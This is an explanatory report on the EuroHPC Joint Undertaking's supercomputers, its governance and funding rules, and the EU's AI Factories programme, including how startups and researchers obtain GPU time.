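# EuroHPC supercomputers and the EU's AI Factories

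## What is the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, and which supercomputers does it run?

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) is an EU public body that buys and runs supercomputers together with the countries that share their cost. As a joint undertaking, it pools money from the Union, participating countries and private members. It is based in Luxembourg and has a mandate until the end of 2033. Its largest machines are LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy, MareNostrum 5 in Spain and JUPITER in Germany. A 2024 amendment to its founding law gave it an AI mission, which it pursues through 19 centres called AI Factories. In January 2026, a further amendment added much larger "AI Gigafactories" and quantum technologies (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

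### Origins and governance

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, created EuroHPC in September 2018 on a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission argued that Europe had none of the world's best supercomputers and depended on foreign suppliers for those it had. Capacity also fell short of demand, and European scientists and companies were taking their data to machines outside the Union, which raised concerns about privacy, trade secrets and data ownership. An earlier EU effort, begun in 2012, had not been enough. Joint purchasing was meant to avoid duplication between countries and reach a scale that separate national budgets would not. EuroHPC chose eight sites for its first supercomputers in June 2019.

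Membership has grown since then. A 2020 Commission proposal on EU Monitor gives 32 countries and two private members. By autumn 2026, the list in EuroHPC JU's *Governing Board* had reached 39 countries. These were all 27 EU members and 12 others, including the United Kingdom, Canada, Israel, Switzerland and Türkiye. Official counts do not always agree. EuroHPC JU's own presentations give 38 participating states in January 2026 and 37 in March.

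Each participating state sends one representative to the Governing Board, as does the Commission on behalf of the Union. The board sets strategy, decides on funding and oversees all purchases. The voting rules appear in the law that replaced the founding act three years later, which the Council of the European Union (2021) adopted as *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173*. Under them the Union holds half of all votes, as a single block, and the states share the other half. How they share it depends on the subject:

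- On general administration, every participating state has an equal vote.
- On the choice of a host for a new machine, only EU member states vote, and a decision needs 55% of them, representing 65% of their population.
- On the purchase and running of a particular machine, votes follow the money each state has put into it, and a decision needs 75% of the total.

In practice the Commission can block anything but can decide nothing alone.

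Three industry associations are private members of EuroHPC JU: ETP4HPC for supercomputing; DAIRO for data, AI and robotics; and QuIC for quantum technology. Under the 2021 regulation, their chairs may attend and speak at board meetings but not vote, and ETP4HPC describes its own chair as a permanent observer. Their formal influence comes through the advisory groups. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update*, a presentation from January 2026, overstates their position by listing them as part of the board.

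### How a machine is paid for and owned

A purchase starts with an open call in which national computing centres offer to house a machine. The winning centre becomes the hosting entity. It must be in an EU member state, so Norway or the United Kingdom can help to pay for a EuroHPC supercomputer but cannot house one. The board compares the candidates on their experience, their buildings and network connections, and the expected cost over the machine's lifetime. The host's government, or a consortium of governments, must also commit in writing to pay whatever the EU does not. EuroHPC and the host then sign a hosting agreement, run a tender for the supplier, and test the finished machine before accepting it. After that, the host operates the machine and reports each January on how users spent its computing time.

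Ownership depends on size. The 2021 regulation distinguishes high-end machines, which reach at least one exaflop (10^18 operations per second), from mid-range machines, which are up to ten times slower:

| | High-end | Mid-range |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | EuroHPC alone | EuroHPC jointly with the host country or consortium |
| EU share of purchase cost | up to 50% | up to 35% |
| EU share of running costs | up to 50% | up to 35% |
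| EU share of computing time | in proportion to its payment, at most 50% | in proportion to its payment, at most 35% |
| End of EU ownership | transfer, sale or scrapping, after at least five years | transfer to the host once the machine has fully depreciated |

The remaining computing time, half or more of the total, goes to the host country or consortium, which distributes it under its own rules. LUMI, Leonardo, MareNostrum 5 and five smaller systems predate this scheme, and the 2018 regulation still governs purchases that began under it.

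The January 2026 presentation gives the purchase budgets. The first programme, which bought the eight early machines, had €510 million, of which the EU paid €240 million. The exascale programme had €567.8 million, half of it from the EU. Mid-range machines and upgrades had €153.1 million, including €53.6 million from the EU. The total is about €1.23 billion, a little under half of it from the EU. These sums cover acquisition only. EuroHPC also pays 50% of the running costs of the largest systems and 35% for mid-range machines and upgrades. Electricity and staff for a large machine become a substantial cost over five years or more.

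EuroHPC's total budget is considerably bigger, because it also covers research, training and network links. In 2021 the Council set the EU contribution at up to €3.08 billion for 2021 to 2027, on condition that participating states at least match it. It asked the private members for a further €900 million, which they can supply partly as work on joint projects.

### Nodes, GPUs and flops

A supercomputer consists of many separate computers, called nodes, connected by a very fast network so that thousands of them can work on one problem. Every node has ordinary processors (CPUs). Some also have GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel. Most AI developers train and run their models on GPUs or similar chips. In January 2026, EuroHPC counted 15,597 CPU nodes and 7,869 GPU nodes in its operational machines. The GPU nodes had 30,324 GPUs in total, or about four each.

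Computing centres allocate time to AI users in GPU hours. One GPU hour is one GPU in use for one hour, so a team that occupies a four-GPU node for a full day uses 96 GPU hours. The team might use them for training, which means building a model from data, or for inference, which means running the finished model for its users. Training a large model occupies hundreds or thousands of GPUs at once and then stops, while inference may need only a few GPUs but needs them whenever a user sends a request.

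A supercomputer's speed is measured in flops, or floating-point operations per second. These operations are additions and multiplications of numbers with a decimal point. A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second and an exaflop is 10^18.

### What the TOP500 measures

The TOP500 ranks the world's fastest supercomputers every June and November by their score on one test, High Performance Linpack. Each machine solves a very large system of *n* linear equations in *n* unknowns, with hardly any zeros among the coefficients, which takes about (2/3)*n*³ operations. The score is that number divided by the running time. Operators choose *n* to suit their machine, usually as large as its memory allows, which keeps the chips busy nearly all the time. JUPITER's score is about 82% of its theoretical maximum, and few real programs come near that.

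For AI, the main difficulty with the ranking is numerical precision. The ranking counts only double-precision results, as heise online explained in *Forschungszentrum Jülich celebrates Europe's first Exaflops Supercomputer*. Double precision stores each number in 64 bits, which gives about 16 significant digits. Climate or materials simulations often need this precision, but neural networks mostly do not. Developers train them with 16 bits or fewer, at which modern GPUs are many times faster. Leonardo's GPU part scores about 0.24 exaflops on Linpack, while EuroHPC JU advertises up to 10 exaflops of "AI performance" for the same chips. Both figures are legitimate, but the second is a theoretical peak at 16 bits, so it isn't comparable with another machine's Linpack score.

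The ranking of supercomputers depends on the test. In November 2026 the Chinese system LineShine led the Linpack ranking with 2.198 exaflops, while the American El Capitan led on a mixed-precision version of the test, which is closer to AI arithmetic, with 16.7 exaflops, according to *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* in the Russian trade publication Открытые системы (2026). A third test, HPCG, imitates simulations that spend most of their time fetching data from memory. El Capitan reached 17.41 petaflops on HPCG, about 1% of its Linpack speed, according to TOP500's *November 2025* (2025).

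None of these tests measures how well AI software runs on a given make of chip, or how long users have to queue. The ranking also covers only machines whose owners submit a result, and many of the largest AI data centres are not on it. TOP500 (2026) recorded 27 new systems in November, by far the fewest ever, and Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, linked this to AI data centres absorbing new hardware. Fifth place is a good result for a scientific supercomputer, but it does not mean that JUPITER is the fifth-largest AI computer in the world.

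### The machines

The table below lists the four largest systems. The speeds are Linpack results from EuroHPC JU's *Two New EuroHPC Systems Join the TOP500* (June 2026), and the ranks are from November 2026.

| Machine | Site | In service | Main AI chips | Measured speed (petaflops) | TOP500 rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | Jülich, Germany | 2025 | about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | 1,000 | 5 |
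| LUMI | Kajaani, Finland | 2022 | about 11,900 AMD MI250X | 379.7 | 11 |
| Leonardo | Bologna, Italy | 2022 | 13,824 Nvidia A100 (custom version) | 241.2 | 13 |
| MareNostrum 5 | Barcelona, Spain | 2023 | 4,480 Nvidia H100 | 175.3 | 18 |

MareNostrum 5 has a second entry, at 68th, for a large partition without GPUs.

GPU hours on different machines are not equivalent. Dividing each machine's Linpack speed by its number of chips gives roughly 42 teraflops (trillions of operations per second) per chip for JUPITER and about 17 for Leonardo, so an hour on a JUPITER chip does about two and a half times as much double-precision work. The ratio will differ for AI work, but the amount of computing in a grant of 50,000 GPU hours still depends on the machine.

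Supercomputers also fall quickly in the rankings. LUMI came third in the world in June 2022 and left the top ten four years later, by which time it had supported more than 4,600 projects, according to LUMI (2026). Upgrades slow the decline somewhat. Leonardo has an extension called LISA, which entered the ranking separately in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). MareNostrum 5 has a newer partition with Nvidia's GB200 chips.

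The five smaller machines of the first generation date from 2021 to 2023:

- **MeluXina**, in Bissen, Luxembourg, pairs a CPU cluster with 800 Nvidia A100 GPUs and ranks 190th.
- **Karolina**, in Ostrava, Czechia, has 576 A100s and ranks 266th.
- **Discoverer**, in Sofia, Bulgaria, is a CPU machine of 1,128 nodes that recently gained 32 Nvidia H200 GPUs, and ranks 339th.
- **Deucalion**, in Guimarães, Portugal, relies mostly on Fujitsu's Arm-based processors, has only 33 GPU nodes, and ranks 377th.
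- **Vega**, in Maribor, Slovenia, was the first EuroHPC machine to start, in April 2021; its CPU part ranks 389th and its GPU part, with 240 A100s, 464th.

Together these five have fewer than 1,800 GPUs, well under a tenth of JUPITER's total. They are useful for smaller projects and for national research communities, but too small for training very large models.

Two mid-range machines joined the list in June 2026. Daedalus, in Lavrio, Greece, uses the same Nvidia chips as JUPITER. It reached 85.69 petaflops and ranked 34th in November. In June, EuroHPC expected to open it fully to European users "shortly". Arrhenius, in Linköping, Sweden, has 1,528 of these chips, reached 66.82 petaflops and ranked 45th. In June, European researchers could already apply for time on it through a call for scientific AI projects.

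EuroHPC expects Alice Recoque, Europe's second exascale system, in 2027 at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, where a consortium of France, the Netherlands and Greece will operate it. Each of its main nodes will combine one AMD processor with four AMD MI430X GPUs, each with 432 gigabytes of memory. Three more machines, CASPIr in Ireland, LEVENTE in Hungary and INNOVATIVE in Italy, were in preparation in March 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *High-Performance Computing* (2026). The AI Factories are adding a separate series of computers designed for AI.

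### JUPITER and the European processor

The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, inaugurated JUPITER on 5 September 2025 at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a research centre in western Germany. Two months later it reached 1.000 exaflops on the Linpack benchmark and ranked fourth on the TOP500, where it was the first system outside the United States to reach that level. It fell to fifth in June 2026, when LineShine entered the list above it. The 2021 regulation had aimed for exascale computing in Europe "around 2022-2024", so JUPITER came about a year late.

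All of that speed comes from the Booster, one of the machine's two planned parts. It has roughly 24,000 GH200 "superchips". Each combines an Nvidia CPU with 72 Arm cores and an Nvidia H100-class GPU in one module, which lets the two exchange data much faster than separate components can. The French company Eviden built the racks, and water cools the chips directly.

The Booster is unusually efficient for its size. It performs 63.3 billion operations per second for each watt, compared with 60.9 billion for El Capitan and 26.2 billion for Aurora, an American machine of almost the same speed. At that rate, a full Linpack run draws about 16 megawatts, compared with 38 at Aurora's efficiency. Several smaller systems are more efficient, and JUPITER ranked 16th in November 2026 on the Green500, which ranks supercomputers by energy efficiency. As of June, it was the most efficient exascale machine.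 Jülich plans to use the waste heat to warm campus buildings.

The second part, the Cluster Module, is for programs that do not suit GPUs and need fast access to memory. It was also supposed to bring a European-designed processor, Rhea1, into the machine. The French company SiPearl developed this Arm-based CPU within the European Processor Initiative, a research programme that EuroHPC took over in 2021. When the programme's second phase ended in March 2026, its partners could show Rhea1 running Linux and the Linpack test on a test board. That is progress for a first chip, but much work remains before it can run a supercomputer partition. EuroHPC's list of machines, with ranks from November 2026, gives a result only for the Booster and no delivery date for the Cluster Module.

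Rhea1 would have done little for AI even if it had arrived on schedule, because it is a CPU and training would still have run on Nvidia's GPUs. The processor initiative did produce test versions of European accelerator chips, including one for the vector arithmetic common in scientific computing. In March 2025, EuroHPC launched DARE, a six-year successor project that aims to turn such designs into products based on RISC-V, an open standard that any company can use without a licence from Arm or Intel. Openchip leads the work on a vector accelerator, Axelera AI on a chip for AI inference, and Codasip on a general-purpose processor. None of these chips is meant for training large models. Alice Recoque will probably include a partition with SiPearl's next CPU, but its GPUs, like those of every EuroHPC machine now in service, will be American.

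## How did AI Factories become part of its work, and how were the sites chosen?

On 13 September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced in her State of the Union address that the EU would open its supercomputers to European AI startups to train their models. EuroHPC ran the machines, but its 2021 regulation did not allow it to offer computing and support tailored to large-scale AI training. The Commission proposed an amendment on 24 January 2024. The Council adopted it as Regulation (EU) 2024/1732 on 17 June, and it entered into force on 9 July, according to EuroHPC JU (2024).

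This was quick partly because the EU treaty lets the Council set up and amend joint undertakings by itself, after consulting the European Parliament and an advisory body, the European Economic and Social Committee. Parliament gave its opinion on 24 April 2024, but the Council did not have to follow it. By contrast, the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, needed the agreement of both institutions. The Commission meant the two laws to complement each other, with the AI Act setting rules for developers and EuroHPC offering them computing power.

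### What the 2024 regulation changed

The amendment gave EuroHPC a seventh objective, to develop and operate AI Factories. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards an EuroHPC initiative* (2024) defines an AI Factory as an organisation, on one site or several, that combines a supercomputer designed or adapted for AI with a data centre, access and support services for AI users, and staff who know how to use such machines for AI.

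The regulation also created a new class of machine, the "AI-optimised supercomputer", whose main purpose is to train large general-purpose models and new AI applications. EuroHPC owns these machines outright, and the Union pays up to half of the purchase price and up to half of the running costs, including user support. Until then, only high-end machines had received such terms. The new class has no minimum speed, so a country that wanted a modest machine could get much better terms by making it an AI machine. The rules on location, computing time and disposal are the same as for high-end machines.

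The main change for users is that every host of an AI-optimised machine must offer a one-stop shop, a single point of contact through which startups, SMEs and scientists can reach its support services. The Governing Board must also set special access conditions, with dedicated access for startups and SMEs. Larger companies and public bodies may use the machines too. Only projects for "trustworthy and ethical" AI in line with Union values are eligible, though the amendment does not define those words. The amendment reserves the machines primarily for developing, testing and evaluating AI and for large scientific computations, and does not list running a finished product for customers among these uses.

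### The calls for hosts

EuroHPC opened two calls for hosts on 10 September 2024, two months after the amendment took effect. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking Launches AI Factories Calls to Boost European Leadership* (2024) sets out the terms. Between them, the calls offered three routes:

- A centre that already hosted a EuroHPC supercomputer could build an AI Factory around it. It had to show that the machine was powerful enough to train large general-purpose models.
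- An existing host could ask for an upgrade that would give its machine more AI capacity.
- A centre could apply for a new AI-optimised supercomputer, whether or not it had hosted a EuroHPC machine before.

On any of these routes, applicants could add an experimental platform for trying out new kinds of AI hardware and software.

The regulation added five criteria for AI machines to the usual ones for hosts. EuroHPC had to consider whether the site was next to an established data centre or had a very fast connection to one, and how well the applicant planned to serve startups and researchers. It also had to consider the support team's experience, plans for cooperation with other AI Factories and EU programmes, and the applicant's contribution to training skilled people. None of the five criteria sets a minimum size for the machine.

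The calls were to stay open until 31 December 2025, with EuroHPC assessing bids at cut-off dates every three months, starting on 4 November 2024. Applicants had only eight weeks to prepare a supercomputer bid for the first cut-off, which favoured centres that already knew the process. Six of the seven winners in that round already hosted a EuroHPC machine or were preparing to. The exception was Stuttgart, which has a long-established national computing centre.

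EuroHPC also limited the Union's contribution to €200 million per machine, which could rise if funds were left over, and €800 million for all of them. This money came from Digital Europe, the EU's funding programme for digital technology. A further €180 million from Horizon Europe, its research programme, was for running the factories and for the experimental platforms, capped at €15 million per factory over three years. At that cap, €180 million would pay for 12 factories and no platforms, so EuroHPC seems to have had fewer sites in mind than the 19 it eventually selected.

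### Three rounds and 13 Antennas

EuroHPC announced its choice of sites in three rounds. In October 2025 it added the Antennas, national support offices without a new supercomputer of their own.

| Announced | Selected | Funding (EU and national) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 7 factories: Finland (LUMI), Germany (HammerHAI, Stuttgart), Greece (Pharos), Italy (IT4LIA), Luxembourg (L-AIF), Spain (BSC, Barcelona), Sweden (Mimer) | about €1.5 billion |
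| March 2025 | 6 factories: Austria (AI:AT), Bulgaria (BRAIN++), France (AI2F), Germany (JAIF, Jülich), Poland (PIAST, Poznań), Slovenia (SLAIF) | about €485 million |
| October 2025 | 6 factories: Czechia (CZAI), Lithuania (LitAI), Netherlands (NLAIF), Poland (Gaia, Kraków), Romania (RO AI), Spain (1HealthAI, Galicia) | over €500 million |
| October 2025 | 13 Antennas | about €110 million |
| **Total** | **19 factories and 13 Antennas** | **about €2.6 billion** |

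EU programmes cover half of the first round's funding, according to Innovation News Network's *EuroHPC unveils €1.5bn funding for Europe’s first AI factories*. ActuIA's *EuroHPC selects six new sites including one in France* gives €485 million for the second round, which is also a combined figure.

The average site in the first round was to receive about €214 million, compared with a little over €80 million in each later round. The March 2025 average was lower partly because two of the six sites needed no new machine. ERA Portal Austria's *EuroHPC JU selects 6 additional AI Factories* (2025) reported that France and Germany put their factories alongside the exascale supercomputers Alice Recoque and JUPITER. Most of the later sites that do need new machines have planned small ones.

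At first, several countries often shared a factory, but later rounds gave more countries their own. EUbusiness counted 15 member states and two other participating states behind the first seven sites. Austria and Slovenia had joined the Italian bid, Czechia and Poland the Finnish one, and Romania the Spanish one. All five later won their own factories, and Poland won two. The 19 factories are in 16 countries, all in the EU.

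The Antennas are a cheaper way to extend the network. An Antenna advises companies and researchers in its own country, helps them adapt their software, and arranges remote access to a partner factory's supercomputer. In January 2026, EuroHPC JU described this as a way to cover the EU without buying a dedicated machine every time. The arrangement also suits countries outside the Union, which cannot house a EuroHPC machine. The British Antenna, for example, works with HammerHAI in Stuttgart. According to the list in EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories*, as of 1 December 2026, Switzerland's Antenna is linked to the Finnish, Italian and Swedish factories, and Ireland's to those in Luxembourg and France. The EU pays about €55 million for the 13 Antennas and their governments match it, making up the €110 million in the table.

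Official documents often quote a much larger figure of about €10 billion, including EuroHPC's January 2026 presentation and June 2026 slides from EU Space (2026). This figure covers all investment in supercomputing infrastructure and AI Factories from 2021 to 2027, including machines such as JUPITER that EuroHPC ordered before AI Factories existed. Neither presentation breaks it down. The 2021 regulation allows for about €7 billion of EuroHPC funding over the same years, if participating states match the EU's maximum contribution and private members pay their full share. The €2.6 billion figure is the better measure for the AI Factories and Antennas themselves, though it counts announced commitments, not money spent.

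### Selected, ordered and running

Selection as an AI Factory does not mean that a site has an AI supercomputer. In January 2026, EuroHPC divided the 19 factories by the state of their machines:

- Three relied on supercomputers that EuroHPC had already installed or planned. These were JUPITER in Germany, Daedalus in Greece and Alice Recoque in France.
- Six were lending users an older machine while they waited for a new one or an upgrade. They were the factories in Barcelona, Bologna, Kajaani, Luxembourg, Sofia and Slovenia.
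- The other ten were waiting for new systems and had no EuroHPC machine listed for the meantime. They were HammerHAI, Mimer, AI:AT, PIAST and the six factories from the third round.

Of these three, only Alice Recoque, the main computer for France's AI Factory, had not arrived by November 2026. EuroHPC JU confirmed that month that it would arrive in 2027.

EuroHPC signed six contracts for AI machines between January and August 2026, all for sites from the first round. The seventh site from that round, Pharos, uses Daedalus.

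| Machine | Contract (2026) | Budget (€ million) | Supplier | Announced timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MareNostrum 5 AI upgrade, Spain | 26 January | about 129 | FSAS Technologies and Telefónica | installation from early 2026 |
| HammerHAI, Germany | 16 March | 55 | HPE | in operation in second half of 2026 |
| Mimer, Sweden | 21 April | 29.8 | Bull | installation later in 2026 |
| IT4LIA, Italy | 22 April | 290 | E4 and Dell | no date in the announcement |
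| MeluXina-AI, Luxembourg | 22 July | 80 | E4 | installation from autumn 2026 |
| LUMI-AI, Finland | 31 August | 387.8 | Bull | in operation in second half of 2027 |

The EU pays half of each of these budgets, which cover purchase, delivery, installation and maintenance. Together they total about €972 million, and LUMI-AI and IT4LIA account for 70% of that. The largest contract is 13 times the size of the smallest.

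The machines differ just as much in capacity. EuroHPC promised around 25,000 advanced AI processors at each of the largest factories in its presentation, about as many as JUPITER has. MeluXina-AI will have 1,008 GPUs and a peak AI speed of over 20 exaflops (EuroHPC JU, 2026). The Italian machine uses the same type of Nvidia chip and should reach more than 160 exaflops (EuroHPC JU, 2026). HammerHAI, which also uses that chip, should reach more than 15. If all three figures use the same numerical precision, the Italian machine will have about 8,000 GPUs and HammerHAI about 750. All three speeds are theoretical peaks for inference, not Linpack results.

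Luxembourg's machine, MeluXina-AI, has also shrunk. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories services* described it as having over 2,100 AI accelerators, more than twice the number in the contract. EuroHPC probably had to tender for it twice. The contract followed a call from February 2026, but an older version of EuroHPC JU's *Procurements of Supercomputers* shows a call for MeluXina-AI open at the same time as HammerHAI's call, which began in April 2025.

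The 2024 regulation lets the Governing Board restrict suppliers for reasons of security or strategic autonomy, but the main AI chips named in the contracts are all American. European components are secondary. HammerHAI and the Italian machine will each have a section with inference chips from the Dutch company Axelera AI, and the Italian machine will also use CPUs from SiPearl, the developer of Rhea1. The French company Bull supplies the Finnish and Swedish systems.

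None of the five new machines had a confirmed start of service by early December 2026. HammerHAI was the closest, with delivery due in the second quarter of the year and operation in the second half. HLRS, the Stuttgart centre that hosts HammerHAI, listed it among its systems in October, but this does not show that users had access. EuroHPC JU's *Contract Signed to Boost MareNostrum 5’s AI Capabilities* (2026) promised "next-generation GPUs" for the Barcelona system without naming a model. The newer GB200 section of MareNostrum 5 may be part of that upgrade.

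Progress is slower at the 12 sites from the later rounds, ten of which need a new machine. When EuroHPC announced the sites, it expected to deploy both groups in 2026 (for the third round, see EuroHPC JU, 2025). It counted the LUMI-AI contract, signed on 31 August 2026, as the sixth for an AI Factory, so none of the ten had a contract by then.

At least three of them had reached the tender stage. EuroHPC JU's tender notice for AI:AT valued the Austrian machine at €32 million and closed in April. Its notice for NLAIF, the Dutch machine, was worth €64.1 million and closed at the end of that month. Bids for Bulgaria's Discoverer++, at €54.2 million, were due on 12 June, and EuroHPC JU still planned to install it by the end of the year, according to *Acquisition, delivery, installation and maintenance of hardware and software of Discoverer++ AI-optimised* (2026). That date looks unrealistic because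 there was no contract by the end of August. In Kraków, the Gaia consortium launched its €70 million project in May 2026 with plans for over 1,000 GPUs, according to W.Media's *€70 Million Gaia AI Factory to be established in Poland* (2026). Most of the ten machines will probably arrive in 2027 or later.

In December 2024, EuroHPC expected the first round of AI Factories to more than double its computing capacity by 2026. Capacity did double, but because of JUPITER, which EuroHPC had bought under its earlier exascale programme.

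### LUMI: from selection to service

The Finnish factory shows how long the process takes for a large machine. EuroHPC selected Kajaani in December 2024. The factory opened in April 2025 and has since offered startups and SMEs expert support and computing time on the existing LUMI supercomputer. EuroHPC invited bids for the new machine, LUMI-AI, in May 2025 and signed the contract with Bull 15 months later (EuroHPC JU, 2026). CSC, the Finnish computing centre that runs LUMI, will install LUMI-AI in a new data centre in Kajaani in the second half of 2027, according to Helenius (2026). If that schedule holds, LUMI-AI will enter service two and a half to three years after Kajaani was selected.

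The EU is paying half the bill, €193.9 million, which is just under the €200 million cap in the original call. Finland, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland share the other half. Norway contributes €20.4 million, about a tenth of the national share. According to Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026), this gives it more computing power and storage than Olivia, its own most powerful supercomputer. Getting more capacity than it has at home is the main reason for a small country to join a consortium. EuroHPC and the consortium will each allocate computing time in proportion to what they paid.

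LUMI-AI will use AMD's MI430X, the same GPU as Alice Recoque. CSC expects it to have ten times LUMI's capacity for AI but less than twice LUMI's capacity for traditional simulation, because new chips have improved mostly at low-precision arithmetic. The system will keep different customers' work separate so that companies can use it for confidential data.

Stuttgart's AI Factory, HammerHAI, had a shorter process and a much smaller machine. EuroHPC selected it in the same round, invited bids in April 2025 and signed the contract 11 months later, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). HammerHAI opened in April 2025, before it had a EuroHPC supercomputer, and offered test access to its partners' computers, an inference service for language models, training courses and consulting. Mimer, in a similar position, had supported more than 200 companies by April 2026, when EuroHPC JU (2026) announced the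 contract for its machine. An AI Factory can therefore begin by offering advice and training and receive its own supercomputer a year or two later.

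## How do companies and researchers get computing time, and does it suit them?

EuroHPC and the host country or consortium each distribute their own share of a machine's time. EuroHPC's share is 35% on the smaller first-generation machines and up to 50% on LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*.

The AI routes draw on the Union's share. Industrial AI projects can use up to 30% of it and scientific AI projects up to 25%, according to EuroHPC JU's June 2025 presentation *AI Factories Access Policy*. Both figures are ceilings, so neither group has a guaranteed minimum. EuroHPC controls half of JUPITER, so if it applied the ceiling evenly across its machines, industrial projects could use up to 15% of JUPITER, or about 3,600 of its 24,000 GPUs. These ceilings predate the dedicated AI supercomputers, and EuroHPC may set different ones when those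 open.

### The national share

A company may also be able to get time on the same machine from the national share. BSC AI Factory's *HPC Access* lists three national routes to MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona. Spain's supercomputing network holds three competitive calls a year for projects that typically last four months. Portugal's InovIA programme gives Portuguese startups and SMEs free time on MareNostrum 5 and Deucalion. Türkiye's research council, TÜBİTAK, runs its own calls.

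In Poland, the national share is not yet open to companies on the same terms. *Making Public Compute Work for Applied AI Startups* (Króliński and Lemke, 2026), a study for the European technology policy think tank interface, attributes this to EU state-aid rules, which restrict selective subsidies to companies because they can distort competition. An exemption covers EuroHPC's half of a machine, so EuroHPC can already give that time away. Poland needs its own aid scheme for the other half and had not settled one by July 2026. Króliński and Lemke suspect that other host countries have the same problem but did not check. The Portuguese programme suggests that a government can solve it.

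### Who can apply, and what it costs

Eligibility depends on the applicant's country and the age of the machine. For supercomputers that EuroHPC acquired before 2020, EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* list 44 eligible countries and territories: the 27 EU members and 17 others, including the United Kingdom, Ukraine and Tunisia. For newer machines, applicants must come from an EU member state or a country associated with the EU's current Digital Europe or Horizon Europe programmes.

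The industrial routes are free for SMEs and startups that use the time for innovation. Other companies can buy time at commercial rates, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*. Króliński and Lemke note that the January 2026 amendment to the EuroHPC regulation also wrote free access into law for SMEs' own innovation projects. In return, users must acknowledge EuroHPC in related publications, help publicise the programme and submit a final report.

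A grant provides only computing time, so the company still pays for its staff and data. The website Granted, which reproduces and annotates funding calls, estimates the commercial value of 50,000 GPU hours at about $150,000, or $3 an hour.

### Three routes for companies

The three industrial calls opened in April 2025 and accept applications all year. Playground is for newcomers, Fast Lane for SMEs and startups that already know how to use a supercomputer, and Large Scale for bigger projects. The terms in the table come from EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025), *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* and *AI Factories Access Calls*. The Playground amount and the Fast Lane minimum come from *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers*, a late-2025 presentation by IT4Innovations, the Czech national computing centre.

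| | Playground | Fast Lane | Large Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU hours | 5,000 | 10,000 to 50,000 | more than 50,000 |
| Duration | 1, 2 or 3 months | 1, 2 or 3 months | 3, 6 or 12 months |
| Target for a decision | 2 working days | 4 working days | 10 working days after a cut-off date |
| Assessment | eligibility and technical check | technical check | technical check and expert review |
| Order | first come, first served | first come, first served | two cut-off dates a month |

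Playground and Fast Lane applicants get computing time without competing on merit, as long as some is still available, their project qualifies and their software can run on the chosen machine. Each of these grants covers only one machine. Large Scale applicants must also convince a panel that their project is innovative and will have an impact. An applicant who has just missed a cut-off waits about two weeks for the next one, so the whole process can take a month. Winners of certain awards from the European Innovation Council, the EU's fund for startups, skip the evaluation and have priority.

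The Fast Lane maximum of 50,000 GPU hours would keep about 23 GPUs busy for 90 days (2,160 hours). A Playground grant would keep just over two busy for the same period. A team can also use its hours faster, for example by running 256 GPUs for eight days on the Fast Lane maximum. Those 50,000 GPU hours are enough to adapt an existing model to a specialised task or to train a small one.

The upper limit for Large Scale is less clear. In the 2025 presentation it was 2.4 million GPU hours, enough to run about 274 GPUs for a year. The 2026 call, as reproduced by Granted, allows up to 4,644,864 GPU hours on MareNostrum 5, but no more than 339,000 in any month. Because grants last at most 12 months, a project can use only about 4.07 million hours, enough to run about 464 GPUs for a year.

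Availability may matter more than any of these limits. According to an undated notice in the same copy of the call, MareNostrum and LUMI's GPU section were closed to new allocations because of exceptionally high demand. MareNostrum and LUMI are two of EuroHPC's four largest systems. A quick decision does not help a company much if the machine it needs is full, particularly if the company has already prepared its software for that machine.

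Competitions also award computing time. In the Large AI Grand Challenge of 2024, four startups shared €1 million and 8 million computing hours, according to *EU boosts European AI developers with the AI Factories call for proposals*. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which closed to applications in April 2026, offered a single project up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for a year (EuroHPC JU, 2026). At the start of 2026, EuroHPC had about 57,000 GPUs in service or soon to be, so the prize could be roughly 1,400 GPUs, or half that if the percentage applies only to the EU's share of computing time.

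### The route for researchers

Universities, research institutes and public bodies apply through a separate call, EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025). Companies can use it only as members of a research project with EU funding. Reviewers score each proposal on excellence, on innovation and impact, and on the quality of the plan. Projects that already have EU research funding have priority and do not need further evaluation. The call has six cut-off dates in 2026, the last on 11 December, and successful applicants should have access within a month of the cut-off. Grants of computing time last six months.

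These grants range from 20,000 to 90,000 node hours, according to IT4Innovations. On nodes with four GPUs, that is 80,000 to 360,000 GPU hours, so even the smallest grant is larger than the Fast Lane maximum. The largest is enough to run about 82 GPUs continuously for the full six months.

Researchers whose main work is simulation use older routes, which are much slower than EuroHPC's AI routes. According to IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*, decisions take up to four months for Regular Access, which has two deadlines a year, and up to six months for Extreme Scale Access, the route for the largest projects. Small grants for testing and developing software take about three weeks.

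### Queues and cloud services

A company that gets a grant shares the supercomputer with other users instead of having its own set of GPUs. A user logs in remotely, copies over data and software, and writes a short script that specifies how many nodes the job needs and for how long. A program called a scheduler puts the job in a queue and starts it once enough nodes are free. The scheduler often assigns whole nodes, in which case a job that needs one GPU uses up hours for all four GPUs in the node. When the job finishes or reaches its time limit, typically a few days at most, the scheduler gives the nodes to the next user. Users whose training runs take weeks have to save their progress regularly and continue in a new job.

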